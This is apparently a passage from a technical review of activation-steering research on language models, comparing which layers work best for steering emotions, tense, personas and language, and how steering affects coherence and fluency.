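| Qwen3-VL 8B | emotion seen in a face | probability of emotion words | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | emotion seen in a face | probability of emotion words | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| Ministral-3 8B | emotion seen in a face | probability of emotion words | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | emotion of written text | score from a classifier | 20 of 28 | 74% |
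| Phi-4-Multimodal | emotion of written text | score from a classifier | 15 of 32 | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | emotion of written text | score from a classifier | 19 of 36 | 54% |

Some of these peaks are imprecise. An appendix to *AutoLexSteer* puts the peak for words in Llama at layer 9, not 11. For the vision models, Xing and colleagues tested only five depths. Their selectivity score is the change in the log-probability of the injected emotion minus the average change for the other five:

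| Relative depth | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26% | 9.58 | 1.93 | 2.30 |
| 39–41% | 9.45 | 2.12 | 2.78 |
| 50% | 9.23 | 2.77 | 2.34 |
| 67–68% | 6.89 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 85–86% | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The scores of all three models drop near the top. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 peak at different depths, 25% and 50%, even though they have related language models and the same number of layers. This difference is much less clear than the drop, because Qwen3-VL's score barely changes between those two depths.

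The results in *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also favour lower layers, although its main experiments didn't include a layer-by-layer sweep of this kind. The researchers steered Qwen3.5-9B towards seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint, asking students to explain their reasoning, or stating the answer. They trained steering vectors for every other layer from 6 to 28 on the model's own responses, which another model had sorted by move. They then left out a third of these layers at a time and measured how often the model made the intended move. Leaving out layers 6 to 12 hurt six of the seven moves, leaving out layers 14 to 20 hurt three, and leaving out layers 22 to 28 hurt none.

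### Why the best depths disagree

The best layer for steering depends only a little on the kind of property being steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers for words, honesty and refusal are within three layers of each other, or within five using the appendix's figure. In Qwen2.5-Omni, joy, anger and sadness peak at layers 18, 17 and 20. But across models and experiments, the best depth for emotion alone ranges from 25% to 74%. The order in Llama fits the idea that behaviours are more abstract than words and need deeper layers, but the steering strength and test prompts also differed.

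Scaling the steering strength differently can move a peak but can't account for the whole disagreement. When Wang, Dang and colleagues raised the strength in Qwen2.5-Omni from 8% to 12% of the hidden state's length, the best layer averaged over emotions moved from 18 to 20. Xing and colleagues also set the strength relative to the length of hidden states, but at 50%, and found peaks at lower layers. They caution that their curves hold for this way of scaling and don't rank the layers in general.

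The number of steered layers matters more. Fawzi and colleagues compared steering twelve layers with steering only layer 20, scaling up the single vector so that the total size of the change was similar. Steering all twelve worked better for all seven moves. But their ablation suggests that layer 20 was a poor choice, since the lowest steered layers mattered most. A single vector at layer 10 might have done much better.

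The ablation has a similar ambiguity. A vector added at layer 6 stays in the residual stream and passes through all the layers above, so it has more opportunities to act than one added later. Training also adjusted all twelve vectors together, so removing the early ones leaves the later ones in conditions they weren't trained for. The result shows that this set of vectors depends on its early members, but it doesn't establish that early layers are the best place to steer.

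I think the most important difference is at which tokens the researchers add the vector and what they measure afterwards. Xing and colleagues add it at the image tokens and measure the next word after "They feel". The change can affect that word only if attention heads in higher layers copy it there, so a vector added late has few layers left in which this can happen. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens draw mostly on what the first half of the layers computed at earlier ones. Wang, Dang and colleagues add their vector while the model writes, including at the latest token, so the change doesn't have to be copied from an earlier token to affect the next word. That would explain why their peaks are in higher layers.

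The depth at which steering has the largest effect can depend on the measure, even within one experiment. In Qwen3-VL, the injected emotion's log-probability rises most at 39% depth, but selectivity is highest at 25% because the other emotions' log-probabilities fall further there. A higher probability also doesn't always change the model's answer. Vectors for disgust made the model choose "disgusted" for less than 1% of 3,500 faces, while vectors for the other emotions made it choose the matching emotion for 14–60%.

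### The best layer for a probe and the best layer for steering

Wang, Dang and colleagues tested probing and steering on the same emotions in the same models. For probing, they collected 375 examples of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness in text, audio and images, and averaged each example's hidden states over its tokens. They trained linear probes on audio or images and tested them on text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, these probes were most accurate at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers.

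For steering, they subtracted the average for neutral examples from the average for an emotion and removed the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. They scaled the result to 12% of the hidden state's length and added it to the hidden state while the model continued 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier estimated how joyful each text was, from 0 to 1. As a control, they used a random direction of the same length.

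| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% confidence interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

At the best layer for probing, the joy vector did no better than a random one. Steering the four middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as effective, which is the paper's headline figure. That ratio compares four additions with one, each at full strength. It breaks down as

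$$\frac{0.549}{0.021} = \frac{0.152}{0.021} \times \frac{0.549}{0.152} \approx 7 \times 4$$

Moving a single addition from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for the factor of seven, and steering three more layers accounts for the factor of nearly four. Wang, Dang and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from which layers are steered rather than how many. In absolute terms, though, the extra layers contributed 0.40 of the 0.53 difference. The factor of seven is also uncertain, because its denominator could be zero.

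A larger sweep confirms that steering works better in the middle layers than at either end. The researchers steered each of the 28 layers separately, using three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, which produced 16,800 texts. The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. For joy it peaked at layer 18, with a change of 0.194. The peaks for anger (0.079) and sadness (0.040) were much smaller. GPT-5.5's ratings of a larger set of steered texts also showed a clear effect for joy but very little for anger or sadness, so the evidence about depth comes mostly from joy.

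The gap between the two peaks also depends on how one reads the probing curve. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probing accuracy had reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, where steering worked best on average. An engineer choosing where to steer would therefore have done better to pick the first layer with nearly full accuracy than the most accurate layer, which was at the top of the stack.

Layer 27 is an extreme case because no attention or feed-forward block remains above it, so a vector added to its output can only shift the logits directly. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that late steering fails because the model's word choice is already fixed. Using the logit lens, they found that the name of the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23. This may contribute, but the lack of later layers is enough to explain the result at layer 27.

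The two peaks were closer together in the other two models. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the best layer for probing was at 81% depth and the best for steering at 48%, while in MiniCPM-o they were at 29% and 54%. The peaks were at least seven layers apart in all three models, more than the five the researchers had set in advance as a criterion. None of the models met the other criterion, a correlation below 0.30 between the probing and steering curves. The correlations were between 0.36 and 0.55, so probe accuracy carries some information about where steering works.

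Wang, Dang and colleagues describe the range from 48% to 74% of model depth as an invariant of the architectures. The range spans about a quarter of the layers and is based on three models. In one of them, MiniCPM-o, joy steering at four layers had no clear effect. The vision models in Xing and colleagues' study peaked between 25% and 50% of depth, mostly outside this range.

The peak of a probing curve is still a poor guide to where to steer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* reached the same conclusion about a dialogue partner's expertise, although its probing and steering peaks came in the opposite order from those in Qwen2.5-Omni. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, whereas steering works only if later layers respond to the direction. In the emotion study, the probes also test how the model represents emotion in its input, while steering is meant to change the emotion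 in what it writes.

### Predicting the best layer

If neither probe accuracy nor relative depth is enough, a combination might be. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that steering at layer $l$ works in proportion to

$$\max(0,\ a_l - \theta) \times \max(0,\ l_{\max} - l - \tau)$$

Here $a_l$ is probe accuracy, $l_{\max}$ is the index of the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The first factor requires the emotion to be readable, and the second enough later layers to act on it. If accuracy is 0.90 at layer 20 and 0.95 at layer 27, the last, then with $\theta = 0.54$ and $\tau = 0$, layer 20 scores $0.36 \times 7 = 2.52$ and layer 27 scores zero.

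The formula gives the right layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and is off by one for Phi-4-Multimodal. But the researchers fitted both thresholds separately for each model to match the steering peak, so they had two adjustable numbers to match one known value. Even then, the formula was nine layers off for MiniCPM-o. It can't yet be used to choose a layer for a new model.

*AutoLexSteer* automatically tries every layer at ten strengths on a set-aside 10% of its test sentences, then keeps the layer and strength that steer best with little damage to fluency. This takes many more runs than a probe, but it measures the effect the engineer wants. Searching over combinations of layers would be much harder, because their effects don't just add up. Among 12 pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-Omni, eight had a larger effect on joy than the sum of their separate effects, while six had a smaller effect on sadness than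 the best single layer.

### Moving vectors and recipes between models

A steering vector from one model usually doesn't work in an unrelated model, because the two models use different directions for the same concept. Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, whose hidden states have the same number of entries. These vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by only 0.04, while Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised it by 4.96.

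They then showed both models the same 3,000 photographs of neutral faces and looked for the rotation $R$ (possibly with a reflection) that best aligned the hidden states $X$ of the first model with the hidden states $Y$ of the second:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X R - Y \rVert$$

After this rotation, the same vectors raised the log-probability by 4.11. A rotation fitted on general ImageNet photographs raised it by 3.33, and a random rotation had almost no effect. The two models evidently arrange emotions in similar ways but along different axes.

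Closely related models don't need this step. Vectors from InternVL3.5, whose language model is based on Qwen3, worked in Qwen3-VL almost as well as Qwen3-VL's own vectors, with a gain of 4.83. Rotating them first made them slightly weaker. Fawzi and colleagues also took their tutoring vectors from the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B and used them unchanged in the base version it was trained from. The base model made the intended move in 64% of responses for hints and in at least 85% for each of the other six moves.

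A method for making steering vectors can fail in some models even when the vectors are made separately for each model. Wang, Dang and colleagues repeated their four-layer joy steering at similar relative depths in the other two models. It worked in Phi-4-Multimodal, with a change of 0.415, but in MiniCPM-o the change was only 0.022, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A poor choice of depth is unlikely to explain the failure, because the steered layers included 18 and 22, which are on either side of MiniCPM-o's best single layer.

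## What steering does to grammar and coherence

According to a common summary, steering early layers breaks grammar, steering middle layers changes meaning, and steering late layers breaks fluency. Experiments give some support to the claim about middle layers, although the best layers for changing meaning vary widely between models. Researchers have measured damage to grammar and fluency less often and in less comparable ways.

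### The Ramp Labs sweep

Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* states the claim most clearly. Ramp Labs, part of a financial software company, built the Steer demo to make a model return to a chosen concept whatever the user asks. For example, a model steered towards expense management answers a question about the weather by comparing temperatures to reimbursement cycles.

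Ramp Labs started with Qwen2.5 7B. Steering the early layers corrupted syntax and grammar, while steering the late layers made the text less fluent without changing its content much. Steering a narrow band of middle layers worked best. These are impressions from using the model, and Ramp Labs gave no figures for each layer.

A larger follow-up test on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, covered every combination of eight sets of layers, five steering strengths, four concepts and eight prompts, producing 1,280 texts. A language model scored each text for coherence and for how densely it used words related to the concept. Texts counted as degenerate if repetition, gibberish or a complete failure to address the topic made them unusable.

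| Layers steered in Gemma 3 27B | Multiplier | Degenerate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 spread-out layers (23, 29, 35, 41, 47) | 0.75 | 0% |
| 12 neighbouring middle layers | 0.75 | 13% |
| 13 neighbouring middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 57% |
| 12 neighbouring late layers (35–46) | 0.55 | 83% |
| 19 neighbouring middle-to-late layers | 0.55 | 100% |
| All 38 candidate layers (16–53) | 0.35 | 73% |

This was an informal company experiment that based each percentage on only about 30 texts, and Ramp Labs warns against treating the results as general properties of the models. The sweep also left out layers 0 to 15 and 54 to 61 because the team had already concluded that steering them damages basic language ability, so it can't test the claim about early layers.

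The fairest comparison for late layers is between the two sets of 12, where the late set produced far more degenerate texts, even at a lower multiplier. But these "late" layers are only 56–74% of the way up the stack, and they include layer 41, which was the best single layer to steer. Layers 35 and 41 also belong to the set of five that never produced a degenerate text, so steering individual layers in this range evidently does little damage. The collapse probably has a lot to do with adding vectors at many consecutive layers, because the additions accumulate.

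Ramp Labs also attributes the success of the five layers to their "global" attention, since steering "local" layers at similar depths worked less well. Gemma 3 alternates five local layers, whose heads can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, with one global layer, whose heads can attend to the whole text. Ramp Labs's explanation is doubtful because both types can attend to everything in a conversation shorter than 1,024 tokens, and a vector added at a local layer reaches a global layer at most five layers later.

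### Steering tense and aspect

If early layers handle grammar, they should be the best place to control it. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested where models respond to steering vectors for two properties of English verbs. Tense places an event in the past, present or future, and aspect describes how the event unfolds, as in "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven".

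Probes could read both properties almost perfectly at their best layers, and already did well on the embeddings, since words such as "was" and "will" give the tense away. For steering, the researchers added a vector at one layer to the hidden state of the latest token, at every step of generation. They tried every layer at many strengths and counted a text as a success only if it had the intended tense or aspect and was not degenerate:

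$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{\text{successfully steered texts that are not degenerate}}{\text{all texts}}$$

| Model | Property | Efficacy when writing any sentence | Best layers across tasks | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | tense | 94% | 11–13 of 32 | 34–41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | aspect | 66% | 14–19 of 32 | 44–59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | tense | 96% | 20–24 of 28 | 71–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | aspect | 51% | 21–24 of 28 | 75–86% |

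None of the best layers are early, and in Qwen they are well into the upper layers. A steering vector there can change a sentence's tense and leave it grammatical, so steering late layers does not always break fluency. However, the table shows only the best layers found in a search, and others may have been nearly as good.

Steering was harder when the prompt called for a particular tense or aspect. When the model had to repeat a sentence or convert it to another form, efficacy ranged from 18% to 73%. Steering tense or aspect often changed the other, even though their directions were nearly orthogonal.

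The right strength depended on the model and the layer. Llama needed multipliers of 5 to 25 and Qwen 100 to 250, mainly because Qwen's hidden states are longer. The choice of tokens mattered just as much. In a small set of examples, Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the past tense while it repeated "It is snowing":

| Tokens steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
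| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| The latest token at every step | It was a day… |

A decoder predicts the verb from the hidden state at "It", so adding a vector at the verb itself is too late to change it. Steering at every step does change the verb, but the vector keeps acting after "was" and disrupts the rest of the sentence. A short intervention when the verb is being predicted therefore worked better than a long one.

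Steering grammar also changed meaning. When prompted for a random sentence without steering, the model wrote about a new policy that "will require all employees to undergo a background check". With the same prompt, steering towards the past produced a sentence about a sunny wedding day, and steering towards the present produced one in which a 25-year-old student describes herself. All three sentences are fluent. The vector used to steer tense may also carry information about the topics that usually go with that tense, or changing the first verb may make other topics more likely. Either way, the layer does not determine whether steering affects grammar or meaning.

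### Choosing between two sentence structures

"I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her" mean the same thing but have different structures. People and language models tend to reuse a structure they have just encountered. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tested whether a steering vector can produce this effect without earlier sentences that use the structure.

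They gave Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, several sentences with the same verb and the same structure. They saved the hidden state at the verb of the last sentence and averaged it over ten such sequences. They then added this vector at the same layer to the verb of a new sentence with no earlier text, and measured the model's preference for the version with "to":

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(\text{version with "to"})}{p(\text{version with "to"}) + p(\text{version without "to"})}$$

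A vector from sentences with "to" should raise the model's preference for "to", and a vector from sentences without "to" should lower it. At layer 10, vectors from both structures often shifted the preference in the same direction. From layer 15 onward, they shifted it in the expected directions for all 22 verbs. The experiment covered only six layers, so the change happens somewhere between 25% and 38% of the way up.

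Probes could already read the structure of the earlier sentences in early layers, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model still has to combine that structure with information about the verb before the structure can affect the choice. The way they made the vectors may also contribute. They did not subtract one structure's vector from the other's, so each vector contains everything the two kinds of sentence have in common. If this shared part dominates at layer 10, it could push the preference the same way in both cases.

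Early layers did respond to a different grammatical change. Each verb tends to occur more in one structure than the other, and Zhou and colleagues edited this tendency inside the steering vectors. The edits had the predicted effect from layer 5, the lowest layer tested. A property of a single word can thus influence sentence structure from a low layer, while the structure of earlier sentences starts to have an effect at higher layers.

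### Breaking grammar and controlling it

Steering controls grammar at a layer if adding a particular vector there changes "It is snowing" to "It was snowing" and leaves the rest intact. This shows that later layers respond to that direction in an orderly way. If the result is instead something like "It snowing the was", steering has broken the grammar, which shows only that later layers depend on something the vector disturbed.

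Early layers could be easy to break without having any special role in grammar. Every later layer depends on them, as Lad and colleagues showed by deleting the first layer. A large enough disturbance there might destroy grammar, facts and topic together, and an observer would notice the broken grammar first. To show that early layers specialise in grammar, researchers would have to add vectors of the same relative size at different layers and find that the early ones damage grammar more than meaning. None of the experiments in this section did this.

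Steering at an early layer doesn't always break grammar either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) steered one model towards the more demanding levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational questions into six levels, from remembering facts to creating something new. With a moderate vector at layer 5, the model went from listing questions about types of graph to asking "how can we interpret the data from it". The text was fluent, but this is only one example.

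### Late layers that break and late layers that don't

At layer 20, a vector of the same kind with the same multiplier produced "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation is important". This repetition could be partly due to stronger steering, and not only to late layers being fragile. Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the average hidden states for neighbouring levels move further apart with depth. The steering vector is the difference between two such averages, so the same multiplier probably adds a longer vector at layer 20 than at layer 5. Raising the multiplier to 5 also produced doubled words. The layer 20 result, too, is based on sample texts from one model.

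Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, scored many more texts. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, to be dismissive towards distressed users, and steered it towards compassion. A fixed vector worked best at layer 29. Beyond layer 30, high steering strengths severely reduced coherence. Layer 30 is only 38% of the way up the model, well before the layers that Ramp Labs calls late.

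A gentler method gave a different result. LiSeCo, which Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, introduced, trains a linear probe at each layer and intervenes only if the probe's score is outside an allowed range. It then makes the smallest change that brings the score back to the limit. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $c$ the limit, the change to a hidden state $h$ is

$$\theta = \frac{c - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

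With a score $w \cdot h$ of 3, a limit of 1 and a vector $w$ of length 2, the method adds $-0.5\,w$, which lowers the score by 2 to the limit. If the score is within the range, the method adds nothing.

Cheng and Amo Alonso used LiSeCo to make three models write in Spanish and varied which layers they steered. They measured fluency by perplexity, calculated with a separate language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

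Here $p_i$ is the probability that the separate model gives to token $i$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among ten tokens. Each table cell gives the average probability that the text is Spanish, followed by the perplexity.

| Layers steered | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.44 / 10.6 | 0.47 / 16.2 | 0.46 / 10.2 |
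| Middle layer only | 0.78 / 9.0 | 0.57 / 8.6 | 0.46 / 11.1 |
| Last layer only | 0.40 / 8.6 | 0.42 / 7.8 | 0.45 / 10.6 |
| Layers 0–7 | 0.80 / 14.1 | 0.76 / 19.5 | 0.46 / 10.7 |
| Layer 8 to the top | 0.99 / 11.0 | 0.99 / 11.8 | 0.92 / 10.6 |
| All layers | 0.99 / 21.5 | 0.98 / 41.8 | 0.96 / 10.4 |

Half of the test prompts were already in Spanish, so values a little below 0.5 probably mean that steering had no effect. Steering from layer 8 upward, roughly the last two-thirds of the stack, gave the best combination of Spanish and fluency. Also steering the first eight layers nearly doubled the perplexity in Llama and more than tripled it in Mistral, while Gemma's barely changed.

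In two of the three models, early steering did more damage than late steering. This is some of the best numerical support for the first part of the three-part claim, though perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it is grammatical. Steering only the last layer had little effect on language or fluency.

These results conflict with the other studies less than they seem to. The successful set includes the middle layers as well as the late ones, so it doesn't show that late layers are the best place to steer. LiSeCo also adds less when steering at lower layers has already made the needed change, whereas a fixed vector adds the same amount every time. The comparison does show that steering can include late layers without ruining the text, provided the changes are small and depend on the existing activations.

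### What a coherence score measures

The studies define "coherence" differently. Herbster and colleagues had a language model rate fluency, structure and grammar from 0 to 100. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) had another model rate, on the same scale, how well an answer made sense as a response to the question. A perfect score required a clear understanding of the question and no sign of confusion. They told the scoring model not to judge whether the answer was correct or logical.

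Neither score is a good test of discourse-level coherence. A high score is better evidence that the text has not collapsed than that its sentences fit together. For example, a fluent story about a vegetarian who happily orders a cheeseburger could score well on both. Asking a model directly about contradictions might not help much, because most models in de Langis and colleagues' story experiment gave similar ratings to consistent and contradictory versions.

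Automatic measures can also miss a change of subject. The filters used by Klerings and colleagues reject texts that lack a verb or repeat too many word sequences, so they catch loops but not a shift from office policy to a wedding. One of their measures multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats. With repetition rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, the result is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.68$, which is above their minimum of 0.5, so the text passes.

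Perplexity can also mislead, since repetitive text may be easy to predict. Izawa and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and coherence when they steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas, including an evil and a humorous one. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the models' ordinary answers had become incoherent. Scores on a test of instruction-following declined only modestly, and at higher strengths than coherence did.

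Scoring one answer at a time misses problems that develop over a conversation. Herbster and colleagues therefore also counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had already appeared. Both counts tend to rise as any conversation gets longer, so the researchers compared steered conversations with unsteered ones.

### Why steered text breaks down

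One proposed cause is that steering creates hidden states unlike any the model encountered in training. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest this explanation for the doubled words at layer 20 but do not test it. Izawa and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they steered towards extreme personas than away from them, as one would expect if extreme personas take the model further from its usual states. But they did not measure how unusual the states were.

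Ramp Labs saw another possible sign of this when, under strong steering, Qwen switched to Chinese in the middle of English answers while Gemma stayed in English. Ramp Labs thinks the vector destabilises what Qwen learned in instruction tuning, so it falls back on its original training data, but this is a guess based on the output. Jung and colleagues showed with random control vectors that vector length alone can't explain every breakdown.

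A second proposed cause is that late layers leave too little computation to absorb the change. The arithmetic at the top of the stack shows how this could lead to repetition. Leaving out the final rescaling, a vector added after the last layer changes the logits to

$$(h + \alpha v)\,W_U = h W_U + \alpha v W_U$$

The second term is the same at every token. If it raises the logit of "graph" by 5, the odds of "graph" against an unaffected word rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, even if the model has just written "graph". If the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can still use the context to suppress a word that has already appeared.

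None of these studies isolated this effect by varying only the number of remaining layers. The effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because coherence in Llama-3.3-70B began to decline with about 50 layers remaining, and LiSeCo's small changes at the last layer left the text fluent.

Errors may also build up over many tokens, because each steered word becomes part of the input for the next, and a small oddity can lead to a larger one. This explanation has the most direct evidence. Herbster and colleagues had a steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself. With a fixed compassion vector, coherence declined over 10 turns, and repetition rose more than it did without steering. With a fixed honesty vector, repetition also rose, but coherence held up over five turns. The vector remained active throughout, so the experiment doesn't separate accumulated errors from the continuing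 effect of steering. Switching the vector off halfway through would show whether the earlier text alone is enough to keep the output degraded.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues propose another cause. The residual stream carries many kinds of information, so a vector taken from it also contains information unrelated to the intended trait. Steering amplifies this noise along with the trait.

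To avoid it, the researchers looked for the attention heads that contribute most to each persona. The persona vector changed direction sharply at one attention layer in each model (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen and layer 14 of 32 in Llama). Within that layer, the same three heads ranked highest for all six personas. Setting the highest-ranking heads in a few of Qwen's layers to zero made instructed personas much weaker but left coherence and MMLU accuracy stable. The researchers then steered only the three top-ranked heads.

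Each method was scored by the strongest trait expression it achieved while keeping coherence at 80 or above, averaged over that range of coherence. For humour in Qwen, steering the three attention heads scored 60.7, while the usual method of steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block scored 17.8. Six personas were each amplified and suppressed, giving 12 cases per model, and head steering was best in 11 of them in Qwen and 9 in Llama.

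When harmful traits were amplified, steering attention heads sometimes did more damage to knowledge and instruction-following than steering the residual stream. For making up facts in Llama, steering the residual stream after attention also gave a better trade-off, scoring 56.3, against 38.5 for steering three heads. Larger models may be harder to steer through attention heads, because Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had relevant heads in several layers.

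The benefit probably comes from a better vector more than from avoiding the residual stream. If a researcher adds $\alpha f_i$ to the output of each chosen head $i$, the attention block's output changes by

$$\alpha \sum_i f_i W_i$$

where $W_i$ is the matrix that maps the head's output back to the full hidden state. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the model then adds this sum to the residual stream. Steering the heads is therefore equivalent to adding one particular vector to the stream just after attention. The comparison supports the idea that ordinary steering vectors contain harmful extra material, but it does not show that the residual stream is the wrong place to add a vector.

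### Keeping hidden states within the normal range

Another remedy is to push each token only as far as necessary. Herbster and colleagues measured how far each hidden state lies along the honesty or compassion direction, and intervened only on tokens below a probe's decision boundary. Their first method moves these tokens to a target based on normal examples of the desired behaviour. Their second reflects them across the boundary.

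Suppose that dishonest text has an average position of 2 along this direction, honest text has an average of 8, and the boundary is at 5. A fixed vector that spans the gap between the averages adds 6 to everything:

| Original position | With a fixed vector | Moved to the target | Reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The fixed vector pushes an already honest token from 8 to 14, which could be far outside the normal range. Moving tokens to a target prevents this. Reflection makes only small changes to tokens near the boundary, but it sets no firm upper limit on where tokens land, so a token at −5 would move to 15. Both methods control only one direction, so the hidden state could still be unusual in other ways.

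For single answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the benefits for coherence were modest. All three methods restored much of the lost honesty and compassion, with coherence between about 87 and 95 at their best settings. The differences were clearer in long conversations, where both selective methods preserved coherence over 10 turns of compassion steering and the fixed vector did not. Reflection caused the least repetition and the fixed vector the most.

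The fixed vector also lowered performance on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, even at its best settings. Izawa and colleagues found stable MMLU scores, perhaps because they used different models, traits and strengths. Reflection preserved these abilities best. Moving tokens to a target preserved them under compassion steering but not under honesty steering in Llama, where ordinary text unrelated to honesty often lay near or below the boundary. This method moved such text all the way to the target, as if it were dishonest, while reflection moved tokens near the boundary only slightly.

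LiSeCo's smallest-change rule similarly left already acceptable text about as fluent as before. All of these selective methods limit the size of the change and skip tokens that don't need it, so we can't tell from the experiments which of the two protects the text. The methods also depend on a boundary that suits the text. In LiSeCo's tests on unfamiliar material, Llama and Mistral still wrote mostly in Spanish, but for prompts containing code, the average probability that Gemma's text was Spanish fell to 0.29. Gemma's errors often involved a related language such as French or Portuguese.
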